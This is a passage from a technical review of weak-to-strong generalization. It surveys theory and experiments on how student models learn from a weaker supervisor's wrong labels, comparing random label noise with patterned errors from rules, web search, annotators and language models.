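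Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that nonlinear networks can also reach the squared error, under an assumption that they support with simulations but do not prove. Their result is for a true function with a single level of complexity. If the function mixes simple and complicated patterns, the student may need to train longer to learn the complicated ones, and by then it has also learned more of the supervisor's error. This shrinks the gain, and a badly chosen stopping time may eliminate it.

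A shortage of labels can also filter the supervisor's error, as in the linear regressions of Zeinalpour and Najafi. When their student has more features than its supervisor, whichever is scarcer, labels or features, determines how much of that error the student learns. Increasing the other only makes the student's estimates more precise. Extra labels therefore help in some of their settings and hurt in others.

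### Correcting answers the supervisor can only guess

*From Linear to Nonlinear*, by Oh, Song and Yun, proves a similar result for classification. Each input contains easy clues to its class, hard clues, or both. The supervisor is linear and cannot use the hard clues, because the same clue can appear with either a positive or a negative sign. The supervisor is almost always right on inputs with easy clues, and right half the time on inputs with only hard ones. The student is a nonlinear network that can use both kinds.

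The student learns the hard clues from inputs that also contain an easy one, because the supervisor labels those correctly. In one simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy clues, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. About three quarters of the inputs with a hard clue therefore had the right label, even though the supervisor couldn't use hard clues. Classification theories based on neighbouring inputs state this kind of imbalance between right and wrong labels as a general condition.

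The supervisor was 85% accurate in this simulation. A student trained on 75 weak labels memorized them and did no better than its supervisor. A student trained on 2,000 also fitted nearly all of its labels, including the wrong ones, but became more accurate than the supervisor. A student trained on 20,000 became almost perfectly accurate early in training, then got worse as training continued. Oh, Song and Yun suggest that once the student has fitted the correct labels, the wrong ones cause most of the further changes to its weights. They prove that the early success occurs, but they don't prove the later decline.

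A similar rise and fall appeared in tests on altered images of handwritten digits, with a gain of about 2.4 points at 1,000 labels and 0.7 points at 2,500. But each figure is an average of only five runs, and results varied by one to four points between runs, so the simulation is better evidence for the mechanism.

### Labels that are barely better than chance

The largest gains from a real supervisor are in Wu and Sahai's *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024). As the amount of data in their model grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches chance, while the student's approaches 100%. The student trains until it fits every weak label. Wu and Sahai also require that the student be able to represent the supervisor exactly, to exclude what they call "more trivial sources of weak labels, such as independent label noise".

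Their student succeeds because the feature that determines the true class is more prominent in its representation than in the supervisor's. Training favors prominent features, so the student picks up the faint trace of this feature in the weak labels. It fits the rest of the labels by spreading small weights over a huge number of other features, which hardly affects its answers on new inputs. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. With too few weak labels, the student also ends up guessing.

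This result is consistent with the limit on squared error because Wu and Sahai measure accuracy. A student whose outputs are tiny but always have the right sign, like the one that learned a scaled-down version of the truth from uniform flips, has a large squared error but perfect accuracy. In some cases, the student even succeeds with weak labels where the same model would have failed if trained on the supervisor's smaller set of true labels. But this depends on a sharp difference in how prominent the right feature is in the two models, and nobody can tell by inspecting a real pair of language models whether they differ in this way.

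### Biased labels

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a much less favorable conclusion in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of different ways of answering, and the task as choosing the right mixture. The supervisor's labels have a consistent bias within each way of answering. The student fits these labels together with examples from the original strong model, which are also biased for the new task. They prove that the student does not converge to the truth, however many examples it has, and that its error stays above a level set by the two biases.

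The student in this model can adjust how it answers, so it can reproduce the supervisor's bias. The bias belongs to the inherited part of the error in the earlier split, and training to the end does not remove it. A test with independent zero-mean noise would be most misleading here, because it would replace a permanent error with one that vanishes as the data grow.

Somerstep and colleagues also consider label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labeled examples in its prompt and writes new labels for its own training. This too falls short of the truth, because the examples generally don't settle which way of answering is right. They describe a statistical procedure that converges to the truth by working backwards from the biased labels, but consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

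A student can outperform its supervisor and still fall short of the truth. In the rent example, the student's error is a fifth of the supervisor's, but more labels would never correct its overestimate of the effect of size. Charikar and colleagues guarantee that the student improves on the supervisor, while Somerstep and colleagues rule out a perfect student.

Neither result guarantees that training on weak labels will make the student better than it was before. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that plain fine-tuning on weak labels made strong models substantially less accurate than they had been, and that accuracy fell further as the labels got worse. On a task that required answering in a particular persona, models trained on refined labels stayed close to their original accuracy or exceeded it. A strong model that already knows most of the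 answers has little to gain from a weak supervisor's labels and can lose accuracy by learning the supervisor's biases.

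## Where the wrong labels lie among the inputs

In regression, a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that the student's features can represent. In Lang and colleagues' theory of classification, a student that gives similar inputs the same answer can get a mislabelled input right if enough similar inputs are labelled correctly. How much the student improves therefore depends on whether the wrong labels are scattered among right ones or fill whole regions of the input space.

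### The objection to class-conditional noise

Much of the theory of weak labels treats them as true labels that a random process has corrupted. Lang and colleagues object that no such process exists when a trained model or a rule produces the labels, because the input then determines the weak label. Class-conditional noise therefore doesn't describe the keyword model, whose errors depend on the text as well as the class.

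Theories that leave out the student cannot explain why it improves. Lang and colleagues apply a 2020 bound from Fu and colleagues to a two-word rule with the same error rate α in both classes. On the reviews that the rule labels, the bound on the student's error is 4α(1 − α). For a rule that is wrong 20% of the time, this is 64%, so the bound allows a student far worse than its labels and gives no reason to expect a better one. A theory from 2016 assumes that the rest of the review adds nothing about the true class once the weak label is known. Under that assumption, no student could improve on its labels.

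### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The theory needs a definition of similarity, which the researcher chooses. The neighbourhood of an input is the set of inputs similar to it. For a text, this could be all its fluent paraphrases, or all texts within a certain distance of it in some model's feature space. The relation has to be symmetric, so if text A is a neighbour of text B, then B is also a neighbour of A.

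A student is robust at an input if it gives the input's neighbours the same answer it gives the input. A weaker version, η-robustness, allows a different answer on a share η of the neighbours.

Expansion measures how closely right and wrong labels are mixed. Take all inputs of one true class and divide them into those with right labels and those with wrong ones. Then pick any set U of rightly labelled inputs. The class has expansion c if

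share of wrongly labelled inputs that have a neighbour in U > c × share of rightly labelled inputs that are in U

for every such set above a minimum size. With c = 0.8, a set containing half of the rightly labelled reviews must have neighbours among more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The condition only has to hold for sets that some student could produce by answering correctly and robustly.

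The keyword model mislabels "A horrible villain, played to perfection" but correctly labels the paraphrase "An incredible villain, played to perfection". A robust student gives both reviews the same label, so if it gets the second right, it also gets the first right.

Lang and colleagues use this to limit the student's error within a class. Let α be the share of wrong labels, D the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with its labels, and ρ the share on which it is not robust. Then

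student's error ≤ D + α·(1 − 3c/2) + ρ·2α/(1 − 2α)

provided that α is below one half and the student fits the labels reasonably well. Without any assumption about neighbours, the limit is

student's error ≤ D + α

because a student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the label or where the label itself is wrong. This second limit is trivial, and it can never be lower than the supervisor's own error. The first can be, if expansion is high and the student is robust and stays close to its labels.

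### Why the bound holds

The argument is simplest with two classes and a student that is robust everywhere. Let m be the share of rightly labelled inputs that the student gets wrong, and k the share of wrongly labelled inputs that it gets right. The student disagrees with its labels in both of these cases, so

D = (1 − α)·m + α·k

student's error = (1 − α)·m + α·(1 − k)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

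student's error = D + α − 2α·k

The student's error therefore depends on how many wrong labels it corrects. The student gets a share 1 − m of the rightly labelled inputs right, and it gives the neighbours of those inputs the same answer. Neighbours in the same class have the same true label, so the student is right about them too, including those with wrong labels. By expansion, these wrongly labelled neighbours make up at least c·(1 − m) of all wrongly labelled inputs, so k is at least c·(1 − m). The requirement that the student fit its labels reasonably well guarantees that 1 − m is at least three quarters, so k is at least 3c/4, which gives the bound.

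Earlier theories of this kind required the student to give most inputs the same answer as all their neighbours, which real networks rarely do. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. If an average of 1% of an input's neighbours get a different answer from it, at most 10% of inputs can have more than 10% of their neighbours answered differently. But this version needs a stricter form of expansion, which must still hold when a small share of the links between neighbours is removed.

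The argument also works in reverse. If a robust student copies the wrong labels on a set of inputs, it must also give those wrong answers to the set's correctly labelled neighbours. If those neighbours outnumber the set, copying the errors makes the student fit its labels worse. A 2020 theory of self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels, relies on this by requiring every sizeable set of wrongly labelled inputs to have more correctly labelled neighbours than members.

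### Scattered errors and whole regions

Suppose again that reviews come in large groups, that all reviews in a group are neighbours, and that a robust student gives each group a single answer. The weak labels are wrong on 20% of the reviews in a class. The table compares three ways of placing these errors, for the student that best fits the weak labels.

| Where the wrong labels lie | Expansion | Disagreement with the labels | Trivial bound | Bound with expansion | Student's actual error |
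|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random over all groups | 1 | 20% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Half scattered, half filling whole groups | 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| All filling whole groups | 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When the errors are scattered, every group contains the same mixture of right and wrong labels. Any half of the groups contains about half of the right labels and half of the wrong ones, so expansion is about 1. When the errors fill whole groups, a correctly labelled review has no wrongly labelled neighbours. Expansion is then zero and the bound reduces to the trivial one, so the theory gives no reason to expect an improvement. A student might still avoid copying some of the errors if it stops training early or treats different reviews as similar.

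The bound in the first row is 10% instead of zero because it assumes that the student gets only three quarters of the rightly labelled reviews right. Lang and colleagues prove a tighter version in an appendix, which works out this share from the student's disagreement with its labels. It gives the exact error in all three rows. With c = 1 and a robust student, the tighter bound is

(D − α)/(1 − 2α)

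which is the earlier formula for uniform noise, rearranged to give a rule's true error from its disagreement with the labels. Random flips thus give the theory its most favourable case. A researcher who tests it only with flipped labels has set expansion close to its maximum before training begins.

Errors determined by the input can also have an expansion of 1. Suppose the supervisor reads only the headline of a review and the student reads only the body. If headline and body are independent among reviews of the same class, the supervisor's errors look random to the student, even though the headline determines them all. Lang and colleagues prove that expansion is 1 in this case, recovering a 1998 result by Blum and Mitchell about models that learn from separate parts of the input. Class-conditional noise would accurately describe the labels for this student. Small feature overlap has a similar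 effect in regression. The objection to class-conditional noise is therefore strongest when student and supervisor rely on the same features, which is likely when two language models read the same text.

### Measuring expansion on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor was a version of the two-word rule that chose the class of the more frequent keyword and gave no label when the two tied. It labelled only 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a network that represents the meaning of whole sentences.

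Measuring expansion required a correctly labelled neighbour for each mislabelled review. A language model paraphrased the review without either keyword, and GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include the keyword that would produce the right label. For example, a negative review that called a film "an incredible burden" became one that called it "a horrible burden". A classifier trained on true labels filtered out paraphrases that changed the sentiment.

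| Class | Expansion | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with the rule | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (negative) | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 (positive) | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The bound is below the rule's error for negative reviews, where the student improved on the rule, and above it for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse. These comparisons use the student's worst results from five training runs. On average, its error on positive reviews was 31%, against 33% for the rule, but it varied by almost five points between runs. Only about 500 test reviews fell into this group, so the data hardly show whether the student improved on them.

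The bounds in the table come from the tighter version. The simpler formula gives 0.09 for negative reviews and the same 0.37 for positive ones. The results differ only for negative reviews because the measured values imply that the student classified at least 97% of the correctly labelled ones correctly. For positive reviews, they imply only at least 75%, which the simpler formula already assumes.

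A student given only the list of words that occurred in a review matched the rule's accuracy in both classes, 89.5% and 67.1%. The reviews and their paraphrases had not changed, so neither had the mixture of right and wrong labels. But this student's prediction depended on the keyword and would change if a paraphrase replaced "horrible" with "incredible", so the student was not robust and high expansion could not improve its accuracy.

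The bounds of 0.05 and 0.37 are not guarantees, partly because the measured expansion is an estimate that may be too high. The theory requires the lowest value over all the students that training could produce, which is too hard to compute, so Lang and colleagues trained the student on five different subsets of the data and used the lowest of the five values. They also left out the term for inputs where the student is not robust. In the tighter bound, each percentage point of such inputs would add about 0.2 points for negative reviews and 0.65 for positive ones.

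The estimate is also closely related to the result it is supposed to explain. For each trained student, it is the share of mislabelled reviews whose rewritten version the student gets right, divided by the share of rightly labelled reviews that it gets right. A student that handles the rewritten versions well will probably handle many of the originals well too. The agreement between bound and outcome therefore supports the theory's account of how students correct errors, but it is weaker evidence that one could predict a gain before training. The estimate also requires true labels to identify the mislabelled reviews.

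Expansion in the other direction was much lower. For negative reviews it was 0.17, above the 0.12 that the self-training theory requires, but for positive reviews it was 0.32, below the required 0.49. The theory could therefore cover the negative reviews but not the positive ones, at least with paraphrases as neighbours.

The largest gap in this evidence is that the supervisor is a two-word rule rather than a small language model. The rule's errors depend on a single word, so a paraphrase can always remove them. A small language model that fails to recognize sarcasm may mislabel a sarcastic review however it is reworded. The review's whole neighbourhood would then be mislabeled, and expansion would be close to zero.

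### Inputs with both easy and hard patterns

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) try to identify the inputs from which a student learns to correct its supervisor. Like Oh, Song and Yun, they distinguish easy patterns from hard ones, which only the student can use. Their "overlap density" is the share of inputs that contain both kinds.

As in that earlier theory, the student learns the hard patterns from inputs that contain both easy and hard patterns, then applies them to inputs with only hard ones, where the supervisor is unreliable. With 10,000 weak labels and an overlap density of 5%, it has only 500 useful examples of the hard patterns. Shin and colleagues connect this to expansion by adapting the earlier bound. In their version, correctly labelled inputs with both kinds must have enough neighbours among the mislabelled inputs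 with only hard patterns.

If labels were flipped at random, overlap density would matter much less. Inputs with only hard patterns would have labels as accurate as the rest, so the student could learn the hard patterns directly from those inputs.

Shin and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew which patterns each input contained. They began with 100 inputs that had only easy patterns and 100 that had only hard ones, then added inputs with both, five at a time. As the number of inputs with both grew, most of the student's gain over its supervisor came on inputs with only hard patterns. When there were few inputs with both, the student did worse than its supervisor on inputs with easy patterns, because the many wrong labels on the other inputs interfered with its training.

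In real text, nobody knows which inputs contain both easy and hard patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate this in two steps. They first set aside the inputs on which the supervisor is least confident and treat them as having only hard patterns. They then classify the remaining inputs as having both kinds of pattern if their internal features resemble those of the inputs set aside, and as having only easy patterns otherwise. The first step can fail if, for example, the supervisor is unsure because a question is ambiguous. The second can also fail, and Shin and colleagues prove that their guarantee for it weakens as the features become noisier and more numerous.

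Shin and colleagues applied the method to 19 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and a linear classifier on the features of Llama 3 8B as the student. They built training sets in which the share of detected overlap inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with this share. It approached its strong ceiling on some datasets, only matched its supervisor or did slightly better on others, and did worse than its supervisor on the rest. Shin and colleagues attribute the poor results to a shortage of overlap inputs or to errors in detecting them.

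The number of wrong labels probably varied with the share of overlap inputs. The inputs without overlap include those on which the supervisor was least confident, where its labels are likely to be least accurate. Replacing them with overlap inputs would then remove wrong labels as well as add useful examples. Some datasets also had few overlap inputs, so a training set with a high share of them had to be small. The artificial data provide cleaner evidence for the mechanism, while the language results show that the detection method can be useful despite its errors.

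Estimating overlap density can also help in choosing where to collect data. In one test, Shin and colleagues divided a dataset into two sources with detected overlap densities of 90% and 10%. Their algorithm sampled from both, estimated the overlap in each, and drew increasingly from the source with the higher estimate. On some datasets, this produced a more accurate student than random sampling did, but Shin and colleagues do not expect the method to work when overlap inputs are rare or hard to detect.

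### Errors concentrated in a group

Wrong labels can also cluster in a minority group. A model that learns to recognize cows mostly from photographs taken in pastures may rely on the grass and then fail on cows in a desert. The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually predicts the right answer but doesn't make it right. Class-conditional noise cannot concentrate errors this way, because it flips the labels of cows in pastures and in deserts at the same rate.

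Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study how the student's performance depends on the minority group's share of the supervisor's training data and its share of the student's. They find that a mismatch between the two shares can prevent any gain, even with unlimited weak labels.

Their theory uses regression. The true value depends only on core features, such as the animal itself, while other features show which group an input belongs to. Both models could represent the truth, but the supervisor learns from a limited number of noisy labels and combines the core features with more of the group features than the student does. In the simplest case, the two models use unrelated group features, the student has unlimited weak labels, and the test data contain both groups equally. Apart from a common factor, the errors are

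supervisor: p + (0.5 − a)²·s

student: 1 + (b − a)²·s

Here a is the minority group's share of the supervisor's data, and b is its share of the student's data. The number s measures how far apart the groups are compared with the variation within them. The number p is one more than the number of group features the supervisor uses, and it is at least 2. With p = 2, s = 20 and a = 0.4, the supervisor's error is 2.2.

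| Minority share in the student's data | Student's error | Gain over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2.8 | −0.6 |

A mismatch between the two models' group mixtures does harm because a fitted model is usually most accurate near the average of its training data. The supervisor's error varies with the group features, but the student cannot see that variation, so it learns the supervisor's error at the average of its own data. The supervisor is most accurate at that average if both models have the same mixture of groups. A different mixture moves the student's average to where the supervisor is less accurate, and more labels from that mixture only make the student learn the error more precisely.

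When the two models share group features, the best mixture for the student can differ from the supervisor's. But in this theory, the student always improves on its supervisor if their mixtures match and there are enough weak labels, and it improves more when the models' group features are less alike.

Like the regression theory of Dong and colleagues, the theory covers only errors that come from noise in the supervisor's training labels. It doesn't cover the errors of a supervisor that cannot tell a cow from its background no matter how much data it has.

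Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on image classification, with ten pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models. They kept the models' features fixed and trained only the final classifier. The original training sets contain few or no minority examples.

| Dataset | Correlation | Minority share in the original training set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird and background | 5% |
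| BFFHQ | Age and gender in photographs of faces | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog and indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |

When the supervisor learned from balanced groups, the average gain rose as the student's data became more balanced. When the supervisor learned from the original, unbalanced mixture, the gain was positive in all four datasets if the student's data had the same mixture, but it shrank as the student's data became more balanced. Balancing the student's data, a common remedy for spurious correlations, made the student less accurate when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data.

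The second result could also arise because a supervisor that has seen few minority images probably mislabels a larger share of them, so a balanced set would contain more wrong labels. The first result is harder to explain this way, because a supervisor trained on balanced groups should be about equally accurate on both. Making the student's data less balanced would then hardly change the number of wrong labels, but the gain still fell.

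Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not require knowing which group an image belongs to. After the usual training, they keep the images on which the student is most confident and retrain it on their weak labels with a more forgiving penalty:

penalty = (1 − P^q)/q

where P is the probability that the student gives to the weak label and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual penalty, −ln P, which grows without limit as P approaches zero. With q = 1, it can never exceed 1. A student that gives a wrong label a probability of only 1% gets a penalty of 4.6 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so it is under less pressure to copy the label.

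They tried the remedy on both kinds of mismatch, a balanced supervisor with unbalanced student data and the reverse. After they excluded pairs in which the stronger model changed with the setting, 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and mismatch remained. Average accuracy improved in 67 of them. The table gives mean improvements as percentages of the accuracy under ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise from 80% to 84% would count as 5%.

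| Dataset | Improvement in average accuracy | Improvement in the worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.02% | 21.14% |
| BFFHQ | 4.32% | 3.81% |
| BG-COCO | 7.50% | 7.73% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.73% | no clearly defined worst group |

Selecting confident images mattered most when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data and the student's data were balanced. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the images instead of the confident ones reduced average accuracy by 4.8 points, while restoring the usual penalty reduced it by only 1 point. The confident images included fewer from the minority group, so selecting them brought the student's mixture closer to the supervisor's, which should help according to the theory. With the opposite mismatch, the two reductions were similar, at 2.8 and 3.3 points.

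## Cases where random noise does more harm than real errors

Most of the comparisons so far found random errors easier to learn from than patterned ones, but two from 2026 found the opposite. On chest X-rays, randomly flipped labels did more harm than a medical model's errors. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, random answers did more harm than wrong answers written by a language model. Studies from 2020 to 2024 also found similar exceptions, though many used errors from web searches or human annotators instead of weak models. Those studies can show what makes random noise more harmful, but not how often this happens in weak-to-strong training.

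### Wrong labels from image search

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2020), Jiang, Huang and colleagues compared random label flips with the mistakes of an image search engine. They used Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of objects and animals, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes, each a make, model and year. They searched Google for images of each class, had three to five people check each result, and collected about 67,000 images with wrong labels. They replaced 5% to 80% of each class's training images with these mislabelled ones. For comparison, they flipped the same shares of the original labels to random other classes.

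The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images when 40% of the training labels were wrong. The peak is the highest accuracy at any point in training.

| Dataset and training | Random flips, peak | Random flips, final | Web errors, peak | Web errors, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 56.9% | 43.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
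| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 40.4% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 69.3% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

Random flips did more harm in every comparison except the peak accuracy of the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet. Training set size does not explain this, since the Mini-ImageNet set with random flips was larger (60,000 images against 50,000). The mixture of web and original images does not explain it either, because when Jiang and colleagues built the training sets from web images alone, final accuracy still varied much less with the noise level than it did under random flips.

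However, the result is limited evidence about weak models, because wrong labels from the web can fall on images that belong to none of the 100 classes. A wrong search result for "ladybug" might show a fly, for example, whereas a random flip might label a photograph of a ladybug as a hot dog. The test images include no flies, so a network can learn to call flies ladybugs without losing test accuracy. A weak model's errors fall on the same kinds of input as the test, so a student that copies them does lose accuracy. Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation, that web errors do less harm because the images resemble correctly labelled ones, and their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

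Compared with training from scratch, pretraining the network on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, raised peak accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by an average of 24 points across noise levels with random flips and 17 with web errors. On Stanford Cars, the gains were 16 and 5 points. Pretraining therefore removes part of the extra harm from random flips, which matters here because weak-to-strong students are usually pretrained. On Mini-ImageNet it removed all of the extra harm to peak accuracy, probably because that dataset's classes come from ImageNet, so the network had already learned them from correct labels.

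The training method can change whether random flips or web errors do more harm. Jiang and colleagues' MentorMix method favors examples whose labels already fit the network's predictions and trains on blends of two images. Compared with standard training, it raised average peak accuracy for networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet from 58.3% to 70.9% under random flips, but only from 64.9% to 67.0% under web errors. Web errors therefore became the more harmful kind under MentorMix. On Stanford Cars, they did less harm than random flips with both methods.

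### Memorization and when training stops

With random flips, the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet lost 21 points between its peak and the end of training. With web errors, it lost 7 points on Mini-ImageNet and less than one on Stanford Cars. Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks learn general patterns before they memorize randomly flipped labels, which produces a peak followed by a decline. Jiang and colleagues take the smaller decline as a sign that networks may not learn clean patterns first when the errors come from the web. But the decline would be just as small if a network learned the patterns first and then memorized web errors that hardly affected its answers on test images.

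In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) measured memorization more directly. They trained a language model to find and classify names in news sentences, using labels with either random errors or real errors from people, automatic rules and GPT-3.5. Training ran for up to 100 passes through the data, and after each pass they compared the model's answers on the training sentences with both the true labels and the noisy ones. The answers were closer to the true labels at first when the errors were random, but closer to the noisy labels from the start when the errors were real.

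The same thing happened in a smaller model and in one without pretraining, although Merdjanovska and colleagues tried the latter on only one set of labels. Real errors follow patterns that a model can learn early, so it does not have to memorize them one by one. Stopping training at the best moment, which the researchers chose using true labels, therefore helped little, raising the model's score by at most 1.1 points on any of their six sets of real errors.

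Zhu and colleagues, whose earlier experiments trained BERT on random and rule-based errors, also compared early stopping with training to the end.

| Data | Kind of error | Wrong labels | Correct labels only | Early stopping | Trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | Uniform noise | 40% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| English news | Uniform noise | 70% | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
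| Film reviews | Uniform noise | 40% | 94.0% | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Yorùbá news | Keyword rules | 33% | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Hausa news | Keyword rules | 50% | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

With 40% random label flips, BERT lost about 8 points on film reviews when training stopped early and 29 when it did not. With labels from the Yorùbá rules, it lost about 10 points either way. Random noise therefore looks more harmful than rule errors if training runs to the end, but less harmful if it stops early. The datasets and error rates differ, so these results don't show which kind of error is worse, but the comparison within each dataset does isolate the effect of early stopping.

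Zhu and colleagues also chose when to stop training without using true labels, by checking accuracy on separate examples with the same kind of noise. On English news with 60% random errors, this lowered accuracy by only about half a point compared with using true labels. The method would be less reliable with weak-model errors, because a model that copied those errors would score higher on the check.

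Random label flips can still severely damage pretrained language models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three models to classify the sentiment of reviews after randomly flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
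| Qwen2-0.5B | 70.0% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.1% | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The near-zero scores before fine-tuning probably mean the models did not yet answer in the required form. With 40% of labels flipped, Qwen2 ended up slightly less accurate than its labels and 12 points less accurate than before fine-tuning. Right labels still outnumbered wrong ones, so averaging should have given a much better result. Memorization or too few labels could explain the shortfall. Individual figures are uncertain, since Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with correct labels. The experiments included no real errors, so they show only that random noise can be harmful.

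The same paper cites Kim and colleagues (2024), who found that methods that train only a small number of added weights usually withstand label noise better than full fine-tuning. The suggested reason is that these methods leave the model less capacity to memorize labels. Burns and colleagues found no significant benefit from one such method when the errors came from a weak model. If students learn those errors as a pattern, limiting memorization would probably not help much.

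### Classes in which most labels are wrong

Merdjanovska and colleagues also compared the harm from real and random errors on the same 5,885 sentences. For each set of labels with real errors, they made one set with uniform noise and one with class-conditional noise, which confused each pair of classes as often as the real errors did. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. A model trained on correct labels scored 94.0.

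| Source of the real labels | Noise in the real labels | Real errors | Class-conditional noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers, correct answer used if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Matching with lists of known names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Vote among 16 rules, lists and models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
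| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |
| Average | | 74.4 | 76.9 | 91.4 |

Uniform noise lowered the model's score least in every row. On average, the model scored 17 points lower with real errors than with uniform noise, and 14.5 points lower with class-conditional noise. Most of the extra harm therefore came from how often the labels confused each pair of classes, rather than from which names were wrong. Merdjanovska and colleagues matched real and class-conditional errors on single words, so the match is only approximate. The class-conditional sets usually contained more errors when counted by whole names, so the comparison probably understates the harm from real errors.

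Class-conditional noise did more harm than the real errors in one row, the vote among 16 sources. Merdjanovska and colleagues do not explain this exception, but it could arise in classes where most labels are wrong. Suppose 60% of organization names carry the label "location". If the wrong labels are spread at random, "location" is the more common label for every kind of organization, and a student that learns the more common label gets the whole class wrong. If the wrong labels are limited to certain kinds of organization, such as football clubs named after cities, the student can still learn to label the other 40% correctly.

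The model trained on labels from the 16 sources found only about 35% of organization names, so most of the training labels for those names may well have been wrong. Nobody has tested whether this explains the exception. The argument also applies to other tasks, because a weak supervisor can have low accuracy in one class even if most of its labels are right. Class-conditional noise with the same flip rates could then do more harm than the supervisor's own errors.

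GPT-3.5 is the only single language model among the six sources, and its errors did clearly more harm than either kind of random noise. It is far larger than the student, so this is not weak-to-strong training, but its errors are more relevant to weak supervisors than crowd workers' errors are.

### Near misses and the number of classes

The accuracy gap between training on human errors and training on random errors almost disappeared in one experiment with 100 classes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid people to relabel the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They compared these labels with class-conditional random noise that had the same confusion rates. With standard training and about 40% wrong labels, CIFAR-10 models trained on random errors were 9.0 percentage points more accurate than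 those trained on human errors, but on CIFAR-100 the difference was only 1.2 points.

Other training methods sometimes did better with human errors than with random ones. Of the 11 methods Wei and colleagues compared on CIFAR-100, five did, each by less than one point. ELR, which adds a term to the training loss to resist wrong labels, did better with human errors on all five CIFAR-10 label sets, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

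The two datasets differ in their labelling errors as well as their number of classes. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and Wei and colleagues reached 40% errors by choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three had given one. This selects images that people find confusing. Each CIFAR-100 image had one annotator, and about 40% of the labels were wrong without any such selection. Some of the CIFAR-100 errors were also true descriptions. For example, a picture of a man holding a flatfish was labelled "man" when the official label was "flatfish". Such a label may do less harm than one that describes nothing in the picture.

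Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, found a similar contrast when they trained a pool of networks on one half of a dataset and had them label the other half. At equal error rates, these labels tended to be harder to learn from than random flips on two-class tasks, but easier on tasks with more classes.

These labels are closer to weak supervision than web or annotator errors are, but each came from a randomly chosen network in the pool. An image that one network in ten gets wrong has a 90% chance of a correct label, whereas a single weak supervisor would give it the same label every time. Choosing networks at random makes the errors partly random, and a single supervisor might do more harm. Gu and colleagues also found that these labels did more harm when the student had no pretraining, so pretraining helps with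 model errors as well as random flips.

They also measured how closely each kind of error resembles human labels on CIFAR-10, on a scale where 0 means identical. Labels from trained models with 13% errors were 0.180 from human labels with the same error rate, compared with 0.196 for class-conditional noise and 0.207 for uniform noise. Model errors were the closest to human labels, but the differences are small, which is one more reason not to treat results on annotator errors as results on weak models.

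Near misses could explain why the number of classes matters. With two classes, every wrong answer is the opposite of the right one. With many, a model or a person tends to mistake a truck for a car, while a random flip may change the label from truck to frog. Training on the frog label could disturb what the network has learned about both trucks and frogs, and might do more damage than training on the car label. Wrong answers written by a language model may also be near misses, which would fit the reinforcement learning result on mathematics.

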